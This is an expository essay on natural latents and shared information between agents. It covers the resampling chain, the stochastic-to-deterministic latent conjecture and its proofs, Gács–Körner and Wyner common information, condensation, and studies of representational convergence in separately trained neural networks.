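Running the chain forever destroys near-invariant information, but stopping too early leaves noise. Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 construction stops after redrawing all the variables once, simultaneously, so each new value X′ᵢ depends only on the old values of the other variables. The list X′ of new values is the candidate latent.

Unlike a step of the ordinary chain, the simultaneous redraw may not preserve the joint distribution. If the coin and its record have a correlation of 0.8, their redrawn values have a correlation of only 0.8³, or about 0.51. But X′ is meant to summarize the old state, so its distribution needn't match the original.

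Their main result is that X′ is not much worse than the best possible natural latent. Suppose there are at least three observed variables, and some latent has mediation error ε_med and strong redundancy error ε_red. Then both errors for X′ are at most

9ε_med + 7ε_red.

Bounding the redundancy error is enough, because for X′ this also limits the mediation error. Each X′ᵢ has the same relation to the old values of the other variables as Xᵢ did. So if Xᵢ contains nearly all the information about X′, X′ accounts for nearly all the dependence between Xᵢ and the other variables.

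The bound can also show that a system has no good natural latent. In their test with 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, X′ had a mediation error of about 0.001 bits but a strong redundancy error of about 2.13 bits. The theorem then implies that no latent for those 24 variables can have both errors below about 0.13 bits. Grouping the measurements defines a different problem, which may have a much better latent.

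### Noise in the latent

These approximate results allow a stochastic natural latent, which may contain noise that the observables don't determine. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a bathroom mirror. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror, and once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. But you can't determine the exact temperature from either observation. You could remove the excess detail by keeping only whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs, though another commenter pointed out that this works only if goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

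In the exact case, the component label removes the excess. When there are errors, nothing guarantees that a similar label exists. For observables X and Y, the three errors of a stochastic natural latent Λ are

I(X; Y | Λ), I(X; Λ | Y) and I(Y; Λ | X).

A deterministic natural latent must instead make I(X; Y | Λ), H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y) small, so X and Y must each nearly determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose errors are at most a constant multiple of the stochastic one's, where the constant doesn't depend on how many values X and Y can take. In April 2025, they offered a $500 bounty for a proof.

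### The failed proof

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof with a constant of 9. It relied on a lemma they had published a day earlier in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They claimed in the lemma that if both redundancy errors of a latent are at most ε, redrawing the latent given one observable makes one error zero and the other at most 9ε.

For the rest of the proof, Wentworth and Lorell looked for a latent that was at least as good as the redrawn one on every condition and couldn't be improved on one condition without getting worse on another. They showed that if two values of such a latent are compatible with the same state of the mirror, they must imply exactly the same probabilities for the mirror, so merging them loses nothing. After all such mergers, each state of the mirror is compatible with only one value of the latent, so the mirror determines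 the latent.

The lemma's proof misused the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). It first replaced the latent with a version that usually takes an uninformative constant value, which makes all the errors as small as we like without changing their ratios. It then relied on a small divergence being close to twice a squared geometric distance between the distributions. But that approximation requires P/Q to be close to one. If P is 0.2 and Q is 0.1, dividing both by a thousand makes their difference tiny but leaves their ratio at two.

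The proof was flawed, and the lemma itself was false. Harwood and Gillen recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they worked through the argument for about 20 hours before they found the problem. Their first counterexample had an error more than ten times the original error, and with Lorell's help they found cases in which this ratio has no upper limit.

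Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy &amp; Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* proves a corrected lemma. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality and the geometric argument works. If the original redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, resampling eliminates one of them and leaves the other at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

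When both errors equal ε, this is 9ε again. A commenter suggested that the original version failed because its assumption weighted errors by the original distribution, while its conclusion weighted them by the resampled one. An outcome that is rare in the original distribution but common after resampling could therefore barely affect the assumption but still make the conclusion false.

The repair wasn't enough to prove the main theorem. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit, and it can be small when the Kullback–Leibler divergence is large, so it doesn't give the bounds on mutual information and entropy that the conjecture requires. Wentworth and Lorell had used the theorem to argue that they could switch to deterministic latents without losing generality, and they had to withdraw that argument. Their guarantees for deterministic latents still held, but it was again unclear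 how often noisy latents could be replaced by deterministic ones.

### Constants, copies and numerical evidence

There are three deterministic latents that anyone can construct for any X and Y. A constant is perfectly redundant, and its only error is the mutual information I(X; Y), which it leaves unexplained. A copy of X is a perfect mediator, and its only error is H(X | Y), because Y may not determine it. A copy of Y has error H(Y | X). Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, therefore concluded that some deterministic latent always has an error of at most

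min[I(X; Y), H(X | Y), H(Y | X)].

The copies are good when X and Y are nearly the same, and the constant is good when they are nearly independent. The difficult cases are in between.

Harwood and Gillen used numerical optimization to compare the best stochastic and deterministic latents for pairs of binary variables, adding up the three errors for each latent. For two fair bits, the ratio of the deterministic total to the stochastic total was largest, at about 1.82, when the bits disagreed about 11% of the time. At that rate, a constant latent and a copy of either bit are equally good, each with a total error of half a bit, while the best stochastic latent they found had a total of about 0.275 bits.

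This stochastic latent is a compromise between a constant and a copy. When the bits agree, it takes their shared value about 95% of the time, and when they disagree, it takes either value with equal probability. This spreads the error over all three conditions, which a deterministic latent cannot do. When the bits disagree at least a quarter of the time, the best latent the optimizer finds is a constant, so the difference between stochastic and deterministic latents disappears.

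Changing the probabilities of the individual bits didn't raise the ratio. For variables with three values, the worst reliable cases had ratios of about 1.79, although the optimizer often got stuck, and larger variables were even harder to search. Harwood and Gillen took these results as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. They came close to a proof for fair bits, where the one missing step was to show that their best stochastic latent was globally optimal.

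They hoped to finish by showing that no stochastic latent could have an error much below the minimum in their formula. A commenter's example rules out this approach in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits are the same and whose other bits are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but I(X; Y), H(X | Y) and H(Y | X) are all k bits. To prove the general case, one has to find the parts of the variables that are worth copying and discard the rest.

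### The proof of August 2026

In August 2026, Lorell published a proof that for any X and Y with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The proof took about a month of work with AI models, which wrote it in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. Lean verified it, and another researcher, who had formalized the conjecture separately, confirmed that it also proved that version.

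The proof was so convoluted that Lorell declined to write it out in prose, and it gives no practical way to find the deterministic latent. Others soon used AI models to reduce the constant to 698, and later work lowered it to 96. The argument for 698 uses maximal correlation, which also determines how quickly a two-variable resampling chain loses dependence on its starting state. Another contributor extended the theorem to any number of observables, for both weak and strong redundancy, with a constant that depends on the number of observables. The best constant for two observables is at least 1.948, so the searches that peaked near 1.82 had missed the worst cases.

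The size of the factor in the guarantee matters in practice. If X is a single bit, a constant or a copy of X always achieves a total error of half a bit or less. A guarantee with a factor of 1,771 improves on this only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.0003 bits. With a factor of 96 the threshold is about 0.005 bits, and with a factor of 2 it would be 0.25 bits.

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors because it can't bound each one separately. One contributor had hoped that the deterministic latent could explain the dependence between X and Y at least as well as the stochastic one, with only the redundancy errors growing. The AI model Claude Opus 5 found a simple counterexample. Let X and Y be fair bits that disagree 10% of the time, and let the stochastic latent equal X 1% of the time and "blank" otherwise. This latent explains 1% of the mutual information, with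 a total redundancy error of about 0.005 bits. A constant explains none of it, so it narrowly fails, though it would be acceptable if we allowed even a slightly larger mediation error. Any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times larger than the stochastic latent's, and this ratio grows without limit as the 1% shrinks.

The theorem also bounds how long the resampling chain preserves a deterministic latent. Suppose Γ is a function of X and Y, and we redraw X given Y. The old and new values of Γ are two independent draws from its distribution given Y, so they differ with probability at most 0.7 × H(Γ | Y), with entropy in bits. The same holds for redrawing Y given X, with H(Γ | X) in place of H(Γ | Y). If the two entropies add up to 0.001 bits, Γ has at most a 0.07% chance of changing in a given sweep, and at least an even chance of staying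 unchanged through 700 sweeps. With the constant of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.00001 bits guarantees that such a Γ exists.

The converse is false because near-invariance tests only for redundancy. In the leaky version of the second table, the block label lasts for hundreds of sweeps, but about 0.2 bits of dependence between X₁ and X₂ remain after conditioning on it.

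## How information-theoretic measures of shared information differ

To measure how much of a dependence the component label explains, we need amounts of information as well as events. Information theory has three standard measures of how much two variables share, and their values can differ greatly for the same pair.

### Three amounts

In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people can agree on without communicating if one sees X and the other sees Y. Each person computes some function of what they see, and the two results must always be equal. The most informative result they can reach is the component label K, so the Gács–Körner common information is

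H(K) = max H(W), over all W with W = f(X) = g(Y).

Two years later, Aaron Wyner asked how much information it takes to explain the dependence between X and Y. Wyner's common information is the least that any mediator W reveals about the pair:

C(X;Y) = min I(X,Y; W), over all mediators W between X and Y.

Mutual information always lies between the two:

H(K) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C(X;Y).

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, give a short proof. Both X and Y determine K, so the mutual information splits into a part due to K and a remainder:

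I(X;Y) = H(K) + I(X;Y | K).

The remainder can't be negative, which proves the first inequality. For the second, let W be any mediator. The pair (X,Y) contains at least as much information about W as X alone does. Because X is connected to Y only through W, X contains at least as much information about W as about Y. Therefore I(X,Y; W) ≥ I(X;W) ≥ I(X;Y).

Consider again the fair coin whose record is wrong 10% of the time. Every combination is possible, so H(K) is zero. Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The mutual information is 1 − h(0.1), or 0.531 bits. Wyner's best mediator is a hidden fair bit, which the coin and the record each copy with an independent error rate of

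a = ½(1 − √0.8) ≈ 5.3%.

The coin and the record disagree when exactly one copy is wrong, which has probability 2a(1 − a) = 10%, as required. The hidden bit gives

C = 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(a) ≈ 0.873 bits.

The coin is also a mediator, but it carries a full bit of information about the pair. The hidden bit carries less because the pair doesn't fully determine it. Even if the coin and the record both show heads, there is a 0.3% chance that the hidden bit is tails.

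An agent that stores the hidden bit for one coin still needs a full bit of memory. The saving appears only with long lists, as in a problem that Robert Gray and Wyner studied. A sender who sees many coins and their records broadcasts one message to Alice and Bob and sends each a private message, so that Alice can reconstruct the coins and Bob the records. The three messages must contain at least 1.469 bits per coin in total. Wyner's measure is the length of the shortest broadcast that keeps the total at this minimum. Here it is 0.873 bits per coin, and each private message contains another 0.298.

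*The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) explains the Gács–Körner measure in the same setting as the longest broadcast possible when neither Alice nor Bob receives more than they need for their own list. With the faulty record, the measure is zero because any useful broadcast includes something irrelevant to at least one of them. Wyner's measure also allows a small chance of error that vanishes as the lists grow. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, show that for some pairs of variables, generating the lists exactly takes more shared information.

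The three measures compare as follows, in bits:

| | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and perfect record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin and record wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| First table | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Second table | 0.971 | 1.181 | 1.430 |
| Two normal estimates of a length, correlation 0.99 | 0 | 2.83 | 3.82 |

### When the amounts coincide

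The gaps between the measures correspond to errors in a natural latent. The difference I(X;Y) − H(K) is the dependence between X and Y that remains once we know K. No other exactly redundant variable leaves less dependence, so this difference is the smallest possible mediation error for a latent with no redundancy error.

For an exact mediator W, we have

I(X,Y; W) = I(X;Y) + I(X;W | Y) + I(Y;W | X).

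The last two terms are the redundancy errors of a stochastic natural latent, so the smallest total redundancy error for a latent with no mediation error is C(X;Y) − I(X;Y). For the coin and the faulty record, the two gaps are 0.531 and 0.342 bits. A latent with a little of each kind of error, such as Harwood and Gillen's compromise between a constant and a copy, can have a smaller total error.

Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, list four equivalent conditions: Wyner's measure equals the mutual information; the Gács–Körner measure equals the mutual information; K is a mediator; and some variable Z exists such that any two of X, Y and Z are independent given the third. Such a Z is by definition an exact stochastic natural latent, so all three measures are equal if and only if X and Y have an exact natural latent.

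Wang and colleagues needed this result for cryptography. Suppose Alice and Bob want to draw X and Y from a joint distribution without either learning more about the other's value than their own value reveals. For the first table, Alice can draw the block and announce it, and then each privately draws a value from that block. For the second table, their values must also tend to match inside the first block, and any messages that achieve this reveal too much. If they can exchange only ordinary messages, they can securely draw only from distributions that have an exact natural latent.

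Information theorists had also studied the trade-off between the three errors before anyone defined natural latents. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (2012) adds a helper who sees both variables and sends Alice and Bob a few bits each so they can agree on more. Its "region of tension" describes which combinations of errors are possible. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) notes that the Gács–Körner and Wyner measures correspond to extreme points on the boundary of this region.

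### Amounts and events

Suppose two smoke alarms always sound together, on 12% of nights. Their mutual information is about 0.53 bits, the same as between a fair coin flip and a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a fact that both variables determine from an imperfect tendency to match. A resampling chain can, because its steps never change whether the alarms sounded, but they eventually make the coin's value independent of its starting value. However, the chain doesn't measure how strong a noisy dependence is.

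The Gács–Körner measure has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that it is discontinuous, while Wyner's measure changes continuously with the joint distribution.

Karakasis and Saad describe several attempts to relax the Gács–Körner condition. In one, Kleinman and colleagues require only that W have the same probability distribution given X as given Y, instead of requiring that X and Y each determine W. If the two distributions must match exactly, the distribution of W depends only on K, as with an exact stochastic natural latent, so the maximum common information is still H(K). The method can find noisy common information only because in practice it penalizes small differences between the distributions instead of forbidding them.

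As variables are added, the Gács–Körner measure can fall while Wyner's rises. Let U, V and T be independent fair bits, and suppose three people know (U, V), (V, T) and (T, U). Any two people have one bit in common, so both measures are one bit for each pair. For all three people, the Gács–Körner measure is zero because the bit any two of them share is unknown to the third. Wyner's measure is three bits because a mediator has to account for all three shared bits.

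The resampling chain also conserves all three bits, since any two people together know everything. In general, adding variables can increase the weakly redundant information but never reduce it. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* holds that no reasonable measure of common information can increase as variables are added. By that standard, what the chain conserves counts as common information only when there are two variables. H(K) is still at most Wyner's measure, because every mediator determines K. But it can exceed the total correlation, as it does for the three bits with an even sum.

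All these measures depend on how we divide the world into variables, so agents have to agree on the division as well as on the probabilities. Mutual information and Wyner's measure tolerate noise, but mutual information doesn't identify any shared variable. Wyner's measure has an optimal mediator, which agents need not use. The Gács–Körner measure identifies a shared variable but ignores every noisy dependence.

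### What different goals make worth remembering

None of these measures depends on an agent's goals. Another approach to the natural abstraction hypothesis starts with decisions. An agent observes the state of the world, stores one of a limited number of messages, and later chooses an action using only the message. We can then ask when agents with different goals would store the same information.

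David Blackwell answered a version of this question in the early 1950s. Suppose one way of storing information produces a message m with probability P(m | x) in state x, and another produces m′ with probability P(m′ | x). Blackwell proved that the first is at least as good for every goal and every set of actions exactly when

P(m′ | x) = Σₘ P(m′ | m) P(m | x)

for some fixed probabilities P(m′ | m). In other words, we can produce m′ by scrambling m, without looking at the state again.

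One direction is easy, since an agent with m can do the scrambling itself and then act as it would have acted on m′. The other direction uses the fact that the ways an agent with m can make its actions depend on the state form a convex set. If m can't reproduce m′, some behaviour that m′ allows lies outside this set, and a hyperplane separates that behaviour from the set. The hyperplane's coefficients define a goal for which m′ is better.

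A record that carries more bits can be less useful for a particular goal. For example, we could store whether a die landed on 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, or only whether the result was odd or even. The first record carries 1.58 bits and the second carries 1 bit, but someone betting on odd or even would choose the second. If there are fewer messages than states, no way of dividing the states among the messages is best for every goal.

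Agents can agree when they care only about some of the state. Suppose Alice sees X₁ but her payoff depends only on her action and X₂. She can group the values of X₁ that lead to the same predictions about X₂. In the first table, she needs to remember only the block, like the agent that predicts from memory, so a single yes-or-no message is enough for every such goal. In the second table, she also has to distinguish row 1 from row 2. If she can store only a yes-or-no message, she would store the block if she were rewarded for guessing the block, but would store whether the row is 1 if she were rewarded for guessing whether X₂ is 1.

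Bob can likewise group the values of X₂ by what they predict about X₁. Wang and colleagues prove that the three measures of shared information are equal if and only if Alice's groups and Bob's groups determine each other. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if the information Alice needs to remember for every goal about X₂ is the same as the information Bob needs to remember for every goal about X₁.

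Agents with different goals can also agree on what to remember if the same information helps each of them reach their goal. Suppose a vault holds ten prizes, and each day's code consists of one of four colours and one of five shapes, chosen independently. Anyone who enters the right shape gets the prize of their choice, while entering the right colour instead works 99% of the time. Agents that can store only four different messages should all remember the colour, whichever prize they want, and agents that can store five should all remember the shape. But the colour and the shape are independent, so an agent with four messages and an agent with five have no information in common.

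This is a problem for any claim that minds of very different capacity will share concepts, because convergence within each level of capacity doesn't guarantee convergence between levels. In other examples, agents agree when they have little memory, disagree when they have somewhat more, and agree again once they can store everything that affects the outcome.

Comparing options by which is better for most goals, rather than for every goal, can produce a cycle, as majority voting can in elections. For most goals, storing A might be better than storing B, B better than C, and C better than A. Averaging the expected payoffs over all goals avoids the cycle, but the answer then depends on how much weight each goal gets.

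The decision approach tolerates noise fairly well, because small changes in the probabilities change expected payoffs only slightly. When one way of storing information is best for every goal, it also identifies a concept, which is its grouping of states. However, the approach requires agents to agree on what actions are possible and how they affect the world, and to have similar amounts of memory.

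### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation concerns how an agent organizes information for later use. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, illustrates it with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at a time, and each notebook behind the desk is tagged with the questions it helps answer. The clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. Storing notebooks takes no effort, but longer ones take more effort to fetch. It is therefore efficient to write each shared fact once, in a notebook tagged with exactly the questions that need it.

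In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables X₁, …, Xₙ. For each group A of these variables there is a latent Y_A, which may be constant. The latents whose groups include Xᵢ must together determine Xᵢ. The score for a query about a group B is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | every Y_D whose group D strictly contains A),

where the sum is over all groups A that overlap B. The entropies are conditional because whenever the clerk fetches a notebook, the notebooks with those tags and more are also on the desk. The clerk can reconstruct the answers from what is on the desk, so the score is never less than the entropy H(X_B) of the answers. In a perfect condensation it equals H(X_B) for every query.

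*Elementary condensation* gives a small example in which a fair coin flip sets the topic to animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each either "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Any two words contain three bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. If one latent stores the topic for all three words, a query about the first two retrieves three bits. If each word has its own complete record, the query retrieves four bits because it includes the topic twice. It also retrieves four if the topic's latent covers only the second and third words, since the first word then needs its own copy of the topic.

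A single irrelevant variable can prevent a latent from being strongly redundant. Condensation avoids this problem by giving each latent its own group of variables. If only two of three variables record a coin flip, condensation stores the flip under those two and ignores the third. Or suppose two gears turn at unrelated speeds in the same warm oil, and we divide each gear into a few large pieces. Only the temperature is strongly redundant over all the pieces. The resampling chain conserves the temperature and both speeds, but as a single label. A condensation stores the temperature under all the pieces and each speed under the pieces of one gear. If there were only one gear, condensation wouldn't separate its speed from its temperature, because the theory combines latents that belong to the same group.

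*A summary of condensation*, published in March 2026, works out how condensation relates to natural latents. In a perfect condensation, each variable in a group determines that group's latent. The latents that belong to more than one variable together form a mediator. They are also weakly redundant, because whichever variable is removed, each latent is still determined by another. By the earlier result about such mediators, together they must be the component label K. A perfect condensation therefore divides K into parts according to which variables record them.

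Conversely, we can turn any strongly redundant natural latent into a condensation by storing it under all the variables and storing each variable's full value separately. If the natural latent is approximate, the condensation's error is at most about twice as large, because the mediation and redundancy errors both contribute.

Eisenstat's agreement theorem concerns two agents who each have a perfect condensation of the same variables. For any group of those variables, each agent's latents for the group and for all larger groups containing it jointly determine the other's. The individual latents may still differ. For the three words, Alice might store 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw", while Bob stores 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Each can translate the other's bit only by knowing the topic. *A summary of condensation* derives the uniqueness of natural latents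 as the special case in which there is no larger group.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible. With three bits whose sum is even, any two bits are independent, so no uncertain fact can be determined from each of two bits separately, and in a perfect condensation each nonconstant latent could belong to only one bit. If the bits are stored separately, a query for all of them requires three bits, one more than they contain. If the whole state is stored once, under all three bits, a query for only one requires two bits. Neither arrangement has the lower score for every query, and the agreement theorem for perfect condensations doesn't apply. The resampling chain conserves the whole state here, but under condensation this kind of synergy is at least not an ideal concept.

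### Condensation with noise

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* divides the gap between the score and its minimum into two parts. The first is dependence between latents that the latents of larger groups don't explain. The second is information in the retrieved latents that we can't recover from the queried variables. The second part is large for the bias of a die, because a query about one roll retrieves the bias, but one roll reveals little about it.

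Eisenstat has therefore proposed a looser condition called almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents and requires them to be nearly independent given the broader latents they have in common. Any sufficiently large set of variables in a latent's group must also nearly determine that latent. In one of Eisenstat's examples, each observation is the sum of rolls of two differently biased dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The biases can qualify as latents because they can be inferred from many sums, even though a single sum gives little information about either die.

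A low score for the relevant queries implies the independence and recovery conditions. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that the converse also requires even a small query to nearly determine every latent it retrieves. The die does not meet this requirement, so it satisfies the independence and recovery conditions without having a low score.

If the groups of variables are sufficiently different, two almost perfect condensations should have latents that approximately match one to one. Otherwise, a small set of one agent's latents should nearly determine each of the other agent's latents. In Eisenstat's example, Alice summarizes a random walk by its positions at the midpoint and quarter points, while Bob chooses other times. Alice's midpoint position needn't match any of Bob's positions, but a few of his positions near that time should give a good estimate of it.

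Loosening the recovery requirement allows some synergy back in. If recovery may require 200 variables, the random polynomial in the earlier code is an almost perfect condensation even if it encodes only noise, because any 200 of its values determine it. Counting variables can also be misleading in ordinary cases. A hundred neighbouring points in a picture may reveal less about the shape of a tree than ten points spread across the tree. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a condition on which sets of variables cover enough of the tree, but someone then has to choose that condition.

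Condensation thus identifies separate concepts and can tolerate some noise, but agents must start with the same given variables. *Condensation and relevance* describes the resulting representation as one in which small pieces of information answer typical questions, so choosing the variables amounts to choosing the questions. The theory also ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks, so a translation between two agents may exist but be impractical.

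The choice of variables caused a problem when *Elementary condensation* applied the score to small language models. The paper used word positions as the given variables and compared methods for extracting features from a model's internal activity. In the openings of children's stories, one method found a feature for "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about all eight positions. In random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately, because a given position had no consistent role across passages. The experiments didn't test whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

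## Evidence from separately trained neural networks

Researchers can compare two trained neural networks directly because they can record every number inside them. They often find that networks trained separately represent the same inputs in similar ways. This is probably the best evidence on whether artificial systems share concepts, although nobody collected it to test what a resampling chain conserves.

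### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input by a vector, a long list of numbers. We can't compare two networks' vectors directly, because the numbers have no common meaning and the lists may have different lengths. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network places close together.

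Vision models received 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and language models received the captions. For each picture-caption pair, a vision model was used to find the ten nearest pictures and a language model to find the ten nearest captions. The score is the fraction of the ten neighbouring pairs that appear on both lists, averaged over all 1,024 pairs, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Better language models agreed more with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the alignment score reached only 0.16, meaning fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Unrelated vectors would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

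They also gave a theoretical argument for convergence. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and each event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If it does this as well as possible, the dot product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

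log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

For example, if a and b each occur 1% of the time and occur together 0.5% of the time, they co-occur 50 times as often as chance predicts, and their pointwise mutual information is about 5.6 bits. Pictures and sentences each correspond one to one with events, so they have the same co-occurrence probabilities. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on sentences therefore learn the same dot products, and their vectors can differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

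Like the natural abstraction hypothesis, this argument starts from dependence between parts of the world. But it uses all of that dependence, even when noisy, whereas a resampling chain conserves only exact redundancy. The one-to-one assumption is also unrealistic because, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### What the similarity scores measure

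Unrelated representations can get high similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes, the width of the networks and their depth. Suppose two networks produce unrelated vectors with d₁ and d₂ independent coordinates, each with variance one. If we estimate the covariance of every pair of coordinates from n inputs, the squares of the estimates add up on average to

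d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

With 1,024 inputs and 1,000 coordinates in each network, this is about 978, even though every true covariance is zero. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 32 layers in one network and 12 in the other, there are 384 chances to find a good match by luck. Larger networks tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations aren't converging.

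Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures. They then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, to find how high a score chance alone could produce. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. With a standard measure that compares all the similarities at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. With the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. The models became more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

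*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the nearest-neighbour score ignores distances, whereas the argument from co-occurrence implies that distances should match across networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that alignment weakens as we require closer agreement between the similarities themselves.

The nearest-neighbour result also depends on the size of the collection. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both match a car to the only other vehicle. With more items available, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the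 collection as neighbours, agreement stayed roughly constant.

They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine-grained structure. This counts strongly against a shared geometry but less strongly against shared concepts, because two people can have the same concept of a car even if one thinks of cars by colour and the other by make.

### Moving a representation between models

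Similar representations may not be interchangeable. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested whether one language model could use another's. They prompted one model, the recipient, with "The capital of Germany is". They then replaced its internal vector at the word "Germany" with another model's vector at the word "France", adjusted by

z′ = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A),

where z is the original vector, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average vectors, R is a rotation and s is a single scale factor. The swap succeeds if the recipient answers "Paris".

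They tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models on 8,800 facts. The median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when they used the recipient's own vector for "France" and at most 2.2% with random or shuffled rotations. More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, which can stretch directions as well as rotate them, did significantly better in one pair and significantly worse in 11.

This experiment is closer to Wentworth and Lorell's translation problem than a similarity score is, because the recipient has to use the translated vector. But Cheng and colleagues fitted the rotation and ran their main test only on facts that both models could recall, so the result shows that a rotation can often translate shared knowledge, not how much knowledge the models share. In a separate test, the other model's vectors helped recipients recall 18% of the facts they stored but couldn't retrieve unaided.

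Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, concluded from this experiment that neural networks are converging on "the same neurons". The experiment doesn't show that, because a rotation can match two representations even if no individual neurons correspond. Each number in the rotated vector is generally a mixture of all the numbers in the original. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for individual neurons that respond similarly in separately trained models and found that their number grows with model size, but less than proportionally.

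A rotation works surprisingly well given how language models are usually trained. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that the usual training objective determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map, which, unlike a rotation, can stretch some directions and shrink others. Yet when the paper used vectors from one model to steer another's output, a rotation achieved 81–92% of the effect of the best linear map in most of the models tested.

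The training process may explain this. Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang proved a version of the hypothesis for a class of deep linear networks, which have many layers but only linear operations. According to a summary by the research institute IAIFI, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, finds solutions that are aligned with one another, even though most of the best solutions for these networks are not. The translation theorems lack a premise about which latents agents prefer, and a similar result for realistic networks could supply it.

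### The same information with a different geometry

None of these experiments tests invariance. They compare the geometry of two representations, which a sigma-algebra leaves out.

For example, suppose there are three equally likely scenes. Alice's network represents them by the numbers 1, 2 and −3, and Bob's represents them by 5, −4 and −1. The correlation between the two networks is zero, because

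1×5 + 2×(−4) + (−3)×(−1) = 0.

No scene has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the nearest-neighbour score is zero too. But each number identifies the scene, so the two representations contain exactly the same information.

Conversely, the two estimates of a stick's length with a correlation of 0.99 have almost the same geometry but share no exact information.

Convergence studies also never test for redundancy within an input, because they give both networks complete pictures or sentences and compare the resulting vectors. If a rotation accurately maps one network's vectors to the other's, each network's representation is approximately a function of the other's. We don't know whether this is because the information was redundant in the environment or because the networks had similar training.

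### Two observations of one scene

A recent theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) comes closer to the idea of redundancy. A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to the two inputs in each of many pairs, called positive pairs. To stop the network from giving every input the same vector, training also requires the vectors' coordinates to vary across inputs and to be uncorrelated with one another.

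Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved that separately trained JEPAs for pictures and text learn the same representation up to a rotation if three assumptions hold: every observation determines the state of the world behind it, the positive pairs relate the same states in both media, and the best solution is unique up to a rotation. They recommend using two observations of one scene as a positive pair, such as two people's captions for the same photograph.

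This resembles the definition of a natural latent. In the paper's model, the details of different observations, such as the wording of two captions, are independent given the scene, so the scene is a mediator. Each caption also determines the scene, so the scene is strongly redundant. The scene is therefore an exact natural latent for the two captions.

We can get from one caption of a scene to another by drawing a scene given the first caption and then a new caption given that scene, which is one sweep of the resampling chain for the caption and the scene. The appendix to Balestriero and LeCun's paper shows that a JEPA learns the functions with the largest eigenvalues for its positive pairs. When those pairs are captions of the same scene, these are the functions whose correlation with their starting values decays most slowly as the chain runs, so in theory the network learns near-invariant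 information.

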